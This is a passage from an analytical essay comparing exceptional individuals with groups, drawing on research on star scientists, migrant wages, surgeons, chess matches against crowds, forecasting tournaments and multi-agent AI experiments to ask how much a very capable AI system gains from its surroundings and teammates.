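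A very capable AI system could be an excellent inventor and still lack this shared experience when it joins a team. It could build up some of that experience by keeping records of earlier projects, which its copies could also use. Its human partners would have to learn its habits for themselves, and might have to start again when a new model replaced it.

### Irreplaceable to some, replaceable to others

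After a leading scientist was lost, their collaborators' output did not recover, which fits the view that stars are irreplaceable. But the subfield soon had enough new papers to make up for the loss, which fits the view that fields recover. Both views can be true because outsiders wrote those papers, not the collaborators.

A subfield's recovery also overstates how well science as a whole recovers. The outsiders did not publish more in total after the star's death. They shifted some effort from other topics, so their new papers in the subfield partly replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. And a count of papers cannot show whether the field missed a discovery that only the star would have made.

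Recovery is easier when one person leaves a large profession than when many leave at once. A small subfield of biology that loses a scientist can attract people from the rest of medicine. German universities in the 1930s lost many scientists within a few years, and the government kept many possible replacements away.

Each star in these studies was one of more than ten thousand elite life scientists, so the estimates measure the value of one more star when there are already many. They would be a poor guide to the value of an AI system so capable that it could solve problems none of those scientists could. But much better ideas might raise collaborators' output only a little if they lack the time or equipment to follow up the ideas they already have.

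A star scientist's death also lowers collaborators' output by less than the star's arrival raised it, because they can still read the star's papers and use what they have learned. The drop therefore greatly understates how much the star helped them. And a star has time to work with only a limited number of people, whereas copies of an AI system could work with every laboratory in a field at once.

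A very capable system could also discourage outsiders, as a star scientist does. If one company kept the system to itself, scientists elsewhere might avoid any topic the company chose. An outsider with an unusual approach would have less reason to stay away if anyone could rent the system, because the outsider could use it too.

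## The same person in different surroundings

A star scientist's death removes the person from their surroundings, but a move to another country or employer lets researchers observe the same person in new ones. They can then estimate how much of that person's output depended on local equipment, colleagues and institutions. These estimates are relevant to how much an isolated AI system would lose by working without such support.

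### The place premium

People in rich countries earn far more than people in poor ones, partly because they have more skills and partly because the same skills produce more there. *The Place Premium* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2008) estimates the size of the second effect. The place premium is the ratio of a worker's pay in the United States to what the same worker would earn at home, adjusted for differences in prices. Among 42 developing countries, the median estimate was 2.7, for Bolivia, and the highest was 8.4, for Nigeria.

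Nobody holds the same job in both countries at once, so the estimate relies on comparing different people. Clemens and colleagues used data on more than two million wage earners to compare Nigerians working in the United States with people in Nigeria of the same sex, education and work experience. These workers are observably identical, meaning they match on everything recorded in the data, but the migrants may be more talented or determined than the people who stayed.

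In a later version, *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers* (2016), Clemens and colleagues asked how large such hidden differences would have to be to explain the whole wage gap. They looked at men in their late thirties with 9 to 12 years of schooling, all of it in their home country. For the median country, migrants earned 4.5 times as much as men with the same recorded traits who stayed home. When they assumed that hidden traits affect who migrates as strongly as age, education and sex do, the ratio fell only to 3.95. For place to make no difference, hidden traits would typically have to matter about twelve times as much as the recorded ones.

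The estimates are less reliable for the very poorest countries. Nigeria's ratio was 16.3 before any correction for hidden traits, about twice the 2008 figure. Clemens and colleagues advise caution with ratios far above 10. In such countries, even educated people may be unable to afford the move, so those who leave could be unusual in other ways.

Immigration law probably sustains much of the premium. People from Puerto Rico and Guam are US citizens and can move to the mainland freely, and those who do earn only 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as observably identical people who stay. An AI model can serve customers abroad without moving. It would face a large earnings gap mainly where a government blocked it or the work needed local equipment and staff.

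### The same migrants before and after

A more direct method is to ask migrants what they earned before they left. *Human Capital and Development Accounting* (Hendricks and Schoellman, 2018) did this for immigrants to the United States and found that those from poor and middle-income countries typically earned two to three times as much after the move. Talent cannot explain the increase, because each migrant is compared only with themselves.

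Hendricks and Schoellman also wanted to know why some countries are so much richer than others, whereas Clemens and colleagues wanted to know how much a worker gains by moving. Tripling a wage is a large gain for the worker, but it is small compared with a thirtyfold gap in output per worker. Hendricks and Schoellman therefore attribute only about 40% of income gaps between countries to place, which includes machinery, technology and institutions. They attribute the other 60% to human capital, meaning everything that makes workers productive and moves with them.

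The two methods are more consistent than they look from their headline figures. In Hendricks and Schoellman's 2017 working paper, migrants from the poorest group of countries, where output per worker is less than a sixteenth of the American level, went from earning $2.82 an hour at home to $8.91 in the United States, a 3.2-fold gain. Yet their American wage was about 19 times that of the average worker back home. Age and education explain a factor of 2.6 of that gap, and hidden traits another 2.3.

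Comparing observably identical workers removes the factor of 2.6 for observable traits but not the 2.3 for hidden ones, so it would give a ratio of about 7.4 (3.2 × 2.3). That is close to what Clemens and colleagues found for Sierra Leone, India and Ghana before they corrected for hidden traits. The disagreement is over the size of that correction. Clemens and colleagues cite 11 studies that recorded migrants' earnings before they left, in which hidden traits inflated the ratio by at most 36%. Hendricks and Schoellman put the figure at 130% for the poorest countries.

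Part of the difference may come from whom Hendricks and Schoellman studied. Their main survey covers people who received permanent residence in 2003. Those from the poorest countries had an average of 13 years of schooling, and only one of them had worked in farming, fishing or forestry, which employ most people in many poor countries. In a larger sample, former farm workers gained 71% more from migration than others did. Giving farm workers their proper weight lowers the human capital share from 62% to 55%.

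Another weakness of following the same people is that migrants often cannot use their skills after they arrive. About two-thirds of those from poor countries moved into an occupation that pays Americans less than their old one does. If a doctor drives a taxi because of licensing rules, the wage gain understates how much American surroundings could raise that doctor's output. When Hendricks and Schoellman correct for this problem, the human capital share falls to about half.

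Besides inborn ability, human capital includes schooling, health and experience, all of which depend on where someone grew up. A country's past influence on its workers therefore counts as part of the person, and only its present influence as part of the place. The same would be true of an AI model, because its weights contain the results of its training wherever it runs.

### If person and place multiply

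To split a productivity gap between person and place, we have to assume how the two combine. In the 2017 working paper, output per worker is 31.8 times as high in the United States as in one of the poorest countries, and a migrant's wage rises 3.2-fold. If wages reflect output, a worker from the poor country would produce 3.2 times as much in the United States as at home. The data contain no Americans who moved the other way, so what they would produce in the poor country depends on the assumption.

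| | In the poor country | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Worker from the poor country | 1 | 3.2 |
| American worker, if person and place add | 29.6 | 31.8 |
| American worker, if person and place multiply | 9.9 | 31.8 |

If the effects of person and place add together, American surroundings raise anyone's output by 2.2. Place then accounts for 2.2 of the total gap of 30.8, or 7%, and the person accounts for the other 93%.

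If the effects of worker and surroundings multiply, American surroundings raise anyone's output 3.2-fold, but their share of the gap, measured in units of output, depends on which change comes first. Moving the poor country's worker to the United States still adds only 2.2, or 7% of the gap. If an American first takes over the job in the poor country, output rises from 1 to 9.9, and that American's move to the United States then adds 21.9, or 71% of the gap.

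Hendricks and Schoellman use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so the shares don't depend on which factor is counted first. The logarithm of 3.2 divided by the logarithm of 31.8 is 0.34, so place accounts for 34% and the person for 66%.

How much an AI system would lose without good surroundings depends on whether the effects of person and place add or multiply. With these numbers, a worker at the American level keeps 93% of their output in the poor country if the effects add, but only 31% if they multiply. Multiplication seems closer to the truth for most work, since a surgeon without an operating theatre can perform few of the usual operations. If the effects do multiply, superior ability is worth most where everything else is already good, as in Kremer's O-ring model, so the owner of a very capable system would usually gain by embedding it in good surroundings.

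Simple multiplication is only an approximation. It predicts that all migrants from a given country will gain in the same proportion, but the factor by which wages rose was about 1.8 times as large for migrants who had never attended high school as for college graduates. Hendricks and Schoellman's explanation is that graduates are scarce in poor countries and plentiful in the United States, so a graduate's skills lose some of their scarcity value on arrival. Multiplication also eventually fails if physical capital stays fixed, because output then levels off.

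All these estimates describe one more worker joining an economy that otherwise stays the same. Millions of copies of an AI model would change the economy they joined, including the price of the skills they supplied.

### Mathematicians with the same score

Exceptional people might depend less on their surroundings than ordinary workers do. Mathematics is a good field for testing this because it needs little equipment and an international contest measures talent early. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, secondary school students from more than 100 countries attempt the same six problems, worth 42 points in total. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed the careers of 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000.

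Each extra Olympiad point predicted 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Gold medallists who completed a doctorate in mathematics were 50 times as likely as graduates of the top ten doctoral programmes to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject.

But participants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule seem to have taken these figures directly from a logarithmic scale, and the ordinary percentages would be closer to 29% and 43%. Either way, the gap is large for people who performed equally well in their teens.

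Much of the gap may arise because fewer participants from low-income countries became mathematicians. They were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and only 22% of all participants earned one. Agarwal and Gaule consider several explanations, including weaker universities and the need to earn money sooner. Students in poor countries might also train harder for the contest because it offers a way into a good university, in which case their scores would indicate less talent than the same scores elsewhere. Agarwal and Gaule doubt this, since rich countries probably have better training camps and materials, but they cannot rule it out.

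They also grouped people by the country they represented, regardless of where those people later worked. Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) studied those who moved, using about 2,200 Olympiad medallists, in *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*. According to its abstract, migrants to the United States are up to six times as productive as migrants to other countries. The abstract of the published version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2023), repeats this.

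The results in the 2021 paper do not support that comparison. The sixfold figure is for invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and it compares medallists who moved to the United States with those who stayed in their home countries. About 0.8% of stayers received an invitation, and moving to the United States was associated with an increase of 5.2 percentage points. Migrants to the United States also had about five times as many citation-weighted publications as stayers (described in the paper as four times more), but only about 1.6 times as many as migrants to countries other than the United States and Britain.

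Even the comparison with stayers probably overstates the effect of moving. Agarwal and colleagues could find the current job and location of only 55% of the medallists, and they assumed the rest had stayed at home. Someone who has left mathematics is harder to find and publishes little, so this assumption makes stayers look less productive. The assumption is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because in the 2023 version most of the gap comes from differences in output among academics rather than from how many people became academics.

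Selection is harder to dismiss, because American universities hire mathematicians for what they have achieved as adults, which an Olympiad score from the age of 18 doesn't capture. Some medallists may have moved because they were already productive. But money also affects who goes. In a survey of more recent participants, 66% of those from developing countries wanted to study in the United States and only 25% did, and many gave cost as a reason for not applying.

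If even part of the gap is causal, exceptionally talented people still depend on their surroundings. Mathematicians hardly need laboratories, so the effect more likely comes from a lack of teachers, colleagues and a salary that leaves time for research.

### Star analysts who change firms

Migrants' careers cannot show which differences between countries matter, because there are so many. Firms in one industry work under the same laws and often use similar equipment, so people who change employers show more clearly what colleagues and the firm itself contribute.

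*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that when star security analysts changed employers, their performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. Security analysts study companies and advise investors on which shares to buy, work that seems to depend mainly on individual judgment. An earlier version of the paper (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) used investment bank records from 1988 to 1996.

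Performance fell most among analysts who moved to weaker firms or without their colleagues. Those who moved between equally strong firms did worse for only two years. Analysts who brought team members with them or joined a stronger firm had no significant decline.

Luck could explain some of the decline. A firm is most likely to hire an analyst after an exceptionally good year, and the next year would probably have been worse anywhere. But if luck were the only cause, the analysts who moved with their teams would have declined too. Still, analysts were not randomly assigned to move with their teams. Those whose colleagues were willing to follow them may have been better than other stars, or their new employers may have invested more in making the move work.

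Investors seem to have doubted that the stars' performance would transfer. Share prices reacted worse when a firm hired a star from a stronger competitor than when it hired from a comparable or weaker one. A buyer of AI could likewise overestimate a model by judging it on results from a company with better data, tools and staff.

### Surgeons at several hospitals

When someone changes jobs, their performance may also change because they are older or at a turning point in their career. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) avoids this problem by studying heart surgeons who worked at more than one hospital in the same period. It covers more than 38,000 bypass operations in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In a typical quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. Most surgeons worked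 under contract, while the nurses and technicians were usually employees of one hospital.

Huckman and Pisano found that surgeons' practice at one hospital did not help their patients at another as much, so their skill was not fully portable. When a surgeon had done one standard deviation more operations at a hospital in the previous quarter, patients' risk of death there was about 19% lower, after allowing for how ill they were. The same increase at other hospitals made no significant difference to that risk.

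One surgeon lost 0.7% of patients at one hospital and 6.8% at another. A fivefold gap remained after adjusting for the patients' condition. Huckman and Pisano chose this case because it was stark, but the average effect is much smaller. They estimate that having every surgeon work at only one hospital would move about 1,400 patients a year to a different hospital for their operations and prevent about 12 of the state's 598 annual deaths.

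The surgeon still mattered a great deal. The earlier death rate among a surgeon's patients across all hospitals predicted how the next patients would fare, but the hospital's earlier death rate did not. The two rates are correlated, though, so the data may not fully separate them.

The local effect could come from familiarity, because people who have often worked together need to say less to each other. It could also come from influence, because a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients can ask for its best nurses and anaesthetists. Huckman and Pisano tried to separate the two by adjusting for each surgeon's share of the hospital's operations. Local practice was still associated with fewer deaths, but its advantage over practice elsewhere was no longer statistically clear.

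Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, gives more direct evidence that familiarity between colleagues matters. Chen used American insurance records for two heart procedures to measure how much the doctor who did the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in this shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 14%.

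Such familiarity resembles the team-specific capital that Jaravel and colleagues found among inventors. Doctors would also have to build up familiarity with a new AI model, which may be one reason many firms have been slow to gain from AI.

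## Contests and experiments that set one person against many

Unlike the studies of migrants, analysts and surgeons, a few chess matches have set one outstanding person against a crowd. Forecasting tournaments and laboratory experiments also compare individuals with groups on the same problems.

### Chess champions against the internet

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, began an internet game against anyone who wanted to play. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the World Team. The team played whichever move got the most votes, even without a majority. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

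In his game against the World, Kasparov was really playing a small team of analysts whose leader the voters trusted. Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten internet voters in 1996, so Microsoft, the host, gave the World four strong young players as advisers. A group of Russian grandmasters also published analysis, and amateurs checked ideas with chess programs. One adviser, 15-year-old Irina Krush, combined everyone's suggestions into a single tree of possible moves. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even when the other three advisers agreed on a different one.

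Computers have since solved the final stage of the game exactly, and the World could still have drawn after move 50. On move 54 Krush recommended giving up a pawn, which loses against best play. The other advisers all recommended moves that would have drawn, but the voters followed Krush. Kasparov also had the unusual advantage of reading the World's public discussion board.

Magnus Carlsen, a five-time world champion, did worse against a larger crowd, drawing after 32 moves in a game played in April and May 2025 (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The World again played the move with the most votes, this time after 24 hours of voting, and five coaches posted advice. The pieces started in semi-random positions, so memorised openings were little use. Chess.com had predicted that Carlsen would almost definitely win by a wide margin (*Announcing: Magnus Carlsen vs.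 The World*, 2025).

The World's players cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move, so the typical participant voted only a few times. On move five, 35% of voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece. It finished 700 votes behind the move that was played, and according to Chess.com's *Magnus Vs. The World Update* it had been leading until team members argued against it.

Chess.com's announcement did not mention chess engines. By 2025 a free engine on a phone could beat Carlsen, and nobody could monitor 143,000 people for engine use. If some of the most active analysts used an engine, the draw partly reflects the engine's strength.

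Other champions have beaten crowds. Viswanathan Anand defeated nearly 70,000 players in 2024, and Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Carlsen won a similar game against Norway in 2014. These few games suggest that a well-advised crowd can come close to a champion. They provide little evidence about crowds without advisers, though Karpov beat one easily.

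### Why a vote can beat its voters and lose to an expert

Suppose a fifth of the voters see the best move and the rest guess, splitting their votes evenly among ten others, which get 8% each. The best move wins with 20%, and the crowd plays better than four out of five of its members. But if a quarter of the voters choose the same tempting but bad move, that move wins. This nearly happened with the bishop move against Carlsen.

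Small differences in error rate also add up over the many moves of a chess game, although not every error loses the game. If a group's vote produces a sound move 98% of the time, the group has only a 29% chance of playing 62 moves without an error. An expert who finds a sound move 99.5% of the time has a 73% chance.

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how a majority vote performs on a question with two possible answers. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right and all of them judge independently, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter has only a 51% chance of being right, it takes about 10,000 voters to reach 98%. With the same number of voters and a 49% chance each, the majority would be wrong 98% of the time.

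This result fails when voters share the same errors. Suppose voters are still right 60% of the time on average, but a quarter of the questions are misleading. Each voter has a 30% chance of answering a misleading question correctly and a 70% chance on the others. A large crowd will then get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, for a total of about 75%. Adding more voters won't change that, so one expert who is right 80% of the time will do better than the crowd, however large it is.

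Averaging numerical estimates works in a similar way. If every estimate has the same bias b, and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of r with each other, the expected squared error of the average of n estimates is

b² + σ²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Suppose there is no bias and σ is 10. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 estimates reduces the typical error from 10 to 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, averaging reduces it only to 5.1, and adding more estimates can't bring it below 5, the typical error when averaging just four independent estimates. A shared bias of 5 would impose the same limit even if the other errors were independent. In these last two cases, the crowd's error is still about half that of its typical member, but an expert with a typical error of 3 is more accurate than the crowd.

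For copies of one AI model that always gave the same answer, r would be 1, and averaging them would gain nothing.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a good test of individuals against crowds because everyone answers the same questions and the outcomes show who was right. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament with thousands of volunteers. The winner, psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, called the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams of about a dozen.

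In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that ordinary teams were about 10% more accurate than the average of a crowd of individual forecasters. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. A dozen carefully chosen people who shared information did better than a much larger crowd. Because they worked as a group, the result does not show that the best superforecaster would have done as well alone.

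A recent comparison supports the same conclusion, but much more weakly. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' predictions for 16 American elections with prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reports an average error score of 0.086 for them and 0.101 for the market (lower is better). These figures assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, but the superforecasters would still lead if she lost. More than a third of the gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. If a few Iowans had voted differently, the comparison could have changed considerably.

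AI forecasters have recently caught up with small teams of experts. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus set ten of its professional forecasters against ten leading AI bots, combined each team's forecasts, and compared them on 99 questions. The bots finished 1.25 points behind, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer.

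Individual Pros kept more of a lead over individual bots than the Pro team kept over the combined bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. The bots therefore seem to have gained more than the Pros from being combined, perhaps because their errors differed more. The bots came from different developers and used different models and methods, so they were much less alike than copies of one model would be.

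Adding more bots eventually made the forecasts worse. In spring, the best bot alone scored 4.51 points below the Pros, while teams of two to ten scored around 2 points below. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than these smaller teams. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the Pros. The few good forecasters had little influence on the result because the team had so many weaker members.

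The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) finds that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, made by Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several models, so it is partly a small group rather than a single forecaster.

The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their predictions, although discussion and updating are what make them good. But the benchmark also favours the humans in one way. As a reader commented on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, it compares each AI system with the median of a whole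 crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them.

Neither side has clearly beaten the much larger crowd that sets market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price for questions it takes from prediction platforms, so a forecaster could nearly match the market by repeating that price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that by August no entrant, including Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, had beaten the market price by a statistically convincing margin.

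In open forecasting tournaments, AI systems compete with anyone who enters. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that make these systems, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August they held five of the top ten places in the unfinished Metaculus Cup, including first. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions. He considers it less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

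In these results, the best AI forecasters do about as well as the best small teams of people. But forecasting may be a poor test for a large lead, because some events are close to unpredictable. Even a far more intelligent forecaster could not predict coin tosses correctly much more than 50% of the time.

### Small groups in the laboratory

Comparing a group of three with one average person is unfair to the individual, because the group has three chances of including someone good. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues therefore compared each group with the best of an equal number of people working alone. In a 2006 study, 760 students tried to work out which of ten letters stood for each number from 0 to 9. On each turn they proposed a sum in letters, got the answer in letters, and guessed the value of one letter.

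Clever questions help solve the puzzle in fewer turns. For instance, the numbers 0 to 9 add up to 45, so asking for the sum of all ten letters immediately reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5. Groups of three, four and five used more complex sums and needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of five did no better than groups of three.

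Unlike people who only vote, the members of these groups could build on each other's reasoning and reject bad ideas before using them. Krush organised the World Team to do the same. But the students had broadly similar ability, and three of them would probably not have beaten someone who already knew the best strategy. Adding members beyond the third also brought no further benefit, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a group of a thousand to do better.

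Psychologists disagree about how much a group's success depends on the ability of its members. Anita Woolley and her colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for more than 40% of the variation in performance. This factor was only weakly related to the intelligence of the average or the smartest member, and more strongly to how well members read other people's emotions and how evenly they took turns speaking.

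Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found almost the reverse in three studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking made no clear difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data the same year and doubted that a single general factor existed. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with data from 1,356 groups. They found a single factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

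If Bates and Gupta are right, adding a very capable AI system to a group should help on most tasks. On Woolley's account it might help much less, especially if the system did most of the talking and people stopped contributing what they knew. The experiments can't show which is right, because no group had a member whose ability was far outside the human range.

### What groups remember

A group can also outperform an individual by keeping skills that no member could reinvent. Maxime Derex and his colleagues (2013) tested this with a computer game in which groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 players learned to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. After each round, players could see how well others in their group had done and copy one of them. Larger groups lost less of what they had first learned, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

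A larger group is more likely to include someone who remembers every step, and the others can then learn from that person. Copies of an AI model would gain little from this, because they all have the same weights, which do not fade. Larger groups also produced more improvements, but a group needs variety to do this. Derex and Robert Boyd found in 2016 that groups whose members could only sometimes see each other's work developed more complex solutions than fully connected groups, whose members soon all copied the same approach.

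The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate the planet mainly because they learn from each other, and less because of individual intelligence. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate nardoo, a plant that the local Yandruwandha people lived on, but did not prepare it safely. Burke and Wills died, while a companion, John King, survived with the Yandruwandha's help. The explorers' intelligence and need to survive did not make up for their lack of knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations.

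Henrich also compares two imaginary populations. A Genius has a 10% chance of working out a certain invention alone, and a Butterfly only a 0.1% chance. But Geniuses have one friend each to learn from, while Butterflies have ten, and anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50% chance of learning it. If x is the share of people who end up with the invention, then among the Geniuses

x = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5x

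which gives 18%. Among the Butterflies the share without it is

1 − x = 0.999 × (1 − 0.5x)¹⁰

which gives an x of 99.9%. While the invention is still rare, each Butterfly who has it passes it on to about five others, so it spreads like an epidemic. Each Genius passes it on to only half a person on average, so it never takes off.

The example assumes a trade-off between intelligence and sociability, but AI copies could have both. If the Geniuses had ten friends each, they would also reach 99.9%. Copies of a model could share a discovery more reliably than Butterflies do, through common records or further training. If the Butterflies' chance of making the invention were zero instead of 0.1%, none of them would have it, however many friends they had.

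The main objection to Henrich's claim is that a species needs a certain level of individual intelligence before its culture can accumulate. Chimpanzees live in groups and learn from each other, yet no group of them, however large, has built a boat. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2010 that people's ability to reason about cause and effect is central to their success, along with language and cooperation. Henrich replies that brains and culture evolved together, since people with more to learn benefited from larger brains. If so, there may be no answer to which mattered more, because each increased the effect of the other.

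Henrich's argument applies less to an AI system that has read most of what people have written, because such a system begins with much of their shared culture. But an AI stranded with Burke and Wills could have helped them only if someone had recorded how to prepare nardoo.

### Two colleagues, or one with AI

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his colleagues tested whether AI could replace a teammate. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 776 employees spent a day developing ideas for new products. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Experts then rated the proposals.

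| | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it, and took about 16% less time than a person working alone without AI. The chatbot seems to have supplied some of a colleague's expertise. Technical staff working alone without it mostly proposed technical ideas, and commercial staff mostly proposed commercial ones, but both groups proposed a more even mix when they used it.

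A pair uses twice as much labour as one person, though, so Laughlin's comparison is fairer. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two independent solo proposals should score about 0.56 standard deviations above average. That is more than twice the gain from working as a pair, provided the company can tell which proposal is better. When only the best idea counts, two people working separately might have competed better against one person with AI than a pair did.

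On average, a second person added almost nothing once AI was available. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth. They did so about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for individuals without AI. A company that wants one excellent product could reasonably care more about the chance of a top proposal than about the average.

The experiment lasted a day and ended with proposals, so it could not show whether the products would sell or whether one person could have developed them. A colleague who knows which factory can make a new bottle adds little to an early idea but helps a great deal six months later, when the product is being developed.

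## Experiments with one strong AI and many agents

In the Procter & Gamble experiment, a chatbot took a colleague's place. Researchers can also compare AI systems with each other, which lets them change the number of workers and keep everything else the same. A developer with a fixed computing budget can use a stronger model, make more attempts with the same model, or divide the work among several agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a web browser. Using a stronger model is like hiring a genius, while the other two options are like hiring more ordinary workers, separately or as a team.

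### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. A model with a 10% chance per attempt reaches 65% in only ten attempts. On hard problems, a model that is ten times as likely to succeed therefore needs about a tenth as many attempts. Enough copies of a weaker model can make up for its lack of skill, unless its chance of success is zero.

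A model's average success rate doesn't show which of these cases applies. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts on a set of 100 problems succeed. If p is 1% on every problem, 100 attempts at each would solve about 63 of them. If p is 50% on two problems and zero on the rest, the model would solve only those two, even with a million attempts at each. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the formula gives only an upper limit when p varies in this way. The share of problems solved levels off at the share the model has any chance of solving.

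Copies of a model are less useful than the same number of different people because the copies all have the same limits. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out that sharing a model does not by itself make attempts at one problem dependent on each other. Separate runs are like rolls of a single die, where no roll affects the next, but if the die has no six, no run can roll one. Different people are like different dice, so a problem that is impossible for one of them may be easy for another. Each failed run is also evidence that the model cannot solve the problem, so after 99 failures the hundredth attempt is less promising than the first was.

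### Finding the right answer

A success among many attempts is useful only if someone can find it. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Brown and colleagues showed in 2024 that in mathematics and programming, the chance of getting at least one right answer keeps rising with more attempts. The chance of selecting a right answer by majority vote or with a model that scores answers levels off well below that. Voting works poorly on hard problems because, as in Condorcet's theorem, adding voters does not help when most of them are usually wrong.

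A checker, such as a program that runs tests on code, can pick out a rare right answer, but its mistakes limit the gain from repeated attempts. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and a checker passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it would pass 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about half the answers that pass would be right, and making more attempts wouldn't change that proportion. If only one attempt in a thousand were right, the proportion would fall to about 9%. Problems that need more attempts therefore also need a more reliable checker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* credits Stroebl and colleagues (2024) with showing that these false passes limit the value of repeated attempts, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

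More answers to the same question do little to expose a bad checker. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a checker tended to make the same mistake on all of a small model's answers to a question, so eight answers gave about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent answers would have.

### Jobs that divide and jobs that don't

Agents in a team can split up a job instead of each attempting all of it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when this helps. They gave single agents and four kinds of team the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, and used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the others, the agents debated, reported to a coordinating agent, or did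 both.

| Task | Success of a single agent | Success of the best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read news about regulation while a second searches a company's filings and a third studies its operations. The best kind of team improved on the single agent's result by 80.8%.

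Planning in Minecraft is sequential, since each step depends on the previous one. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents then used much of their budget on messages. In Minecraft, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

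Across all the tasks and kinds of team, using a team instead of a single agent lowered performance by 0.3% on average. Teams whose agents worked separately did worst, succeeding 37.0% of the time, compared with 46.6% for single agents. This result is weak evidence about repeated attempts with a good checker, because each agent had only part of the budget and nothing selected the best answer.

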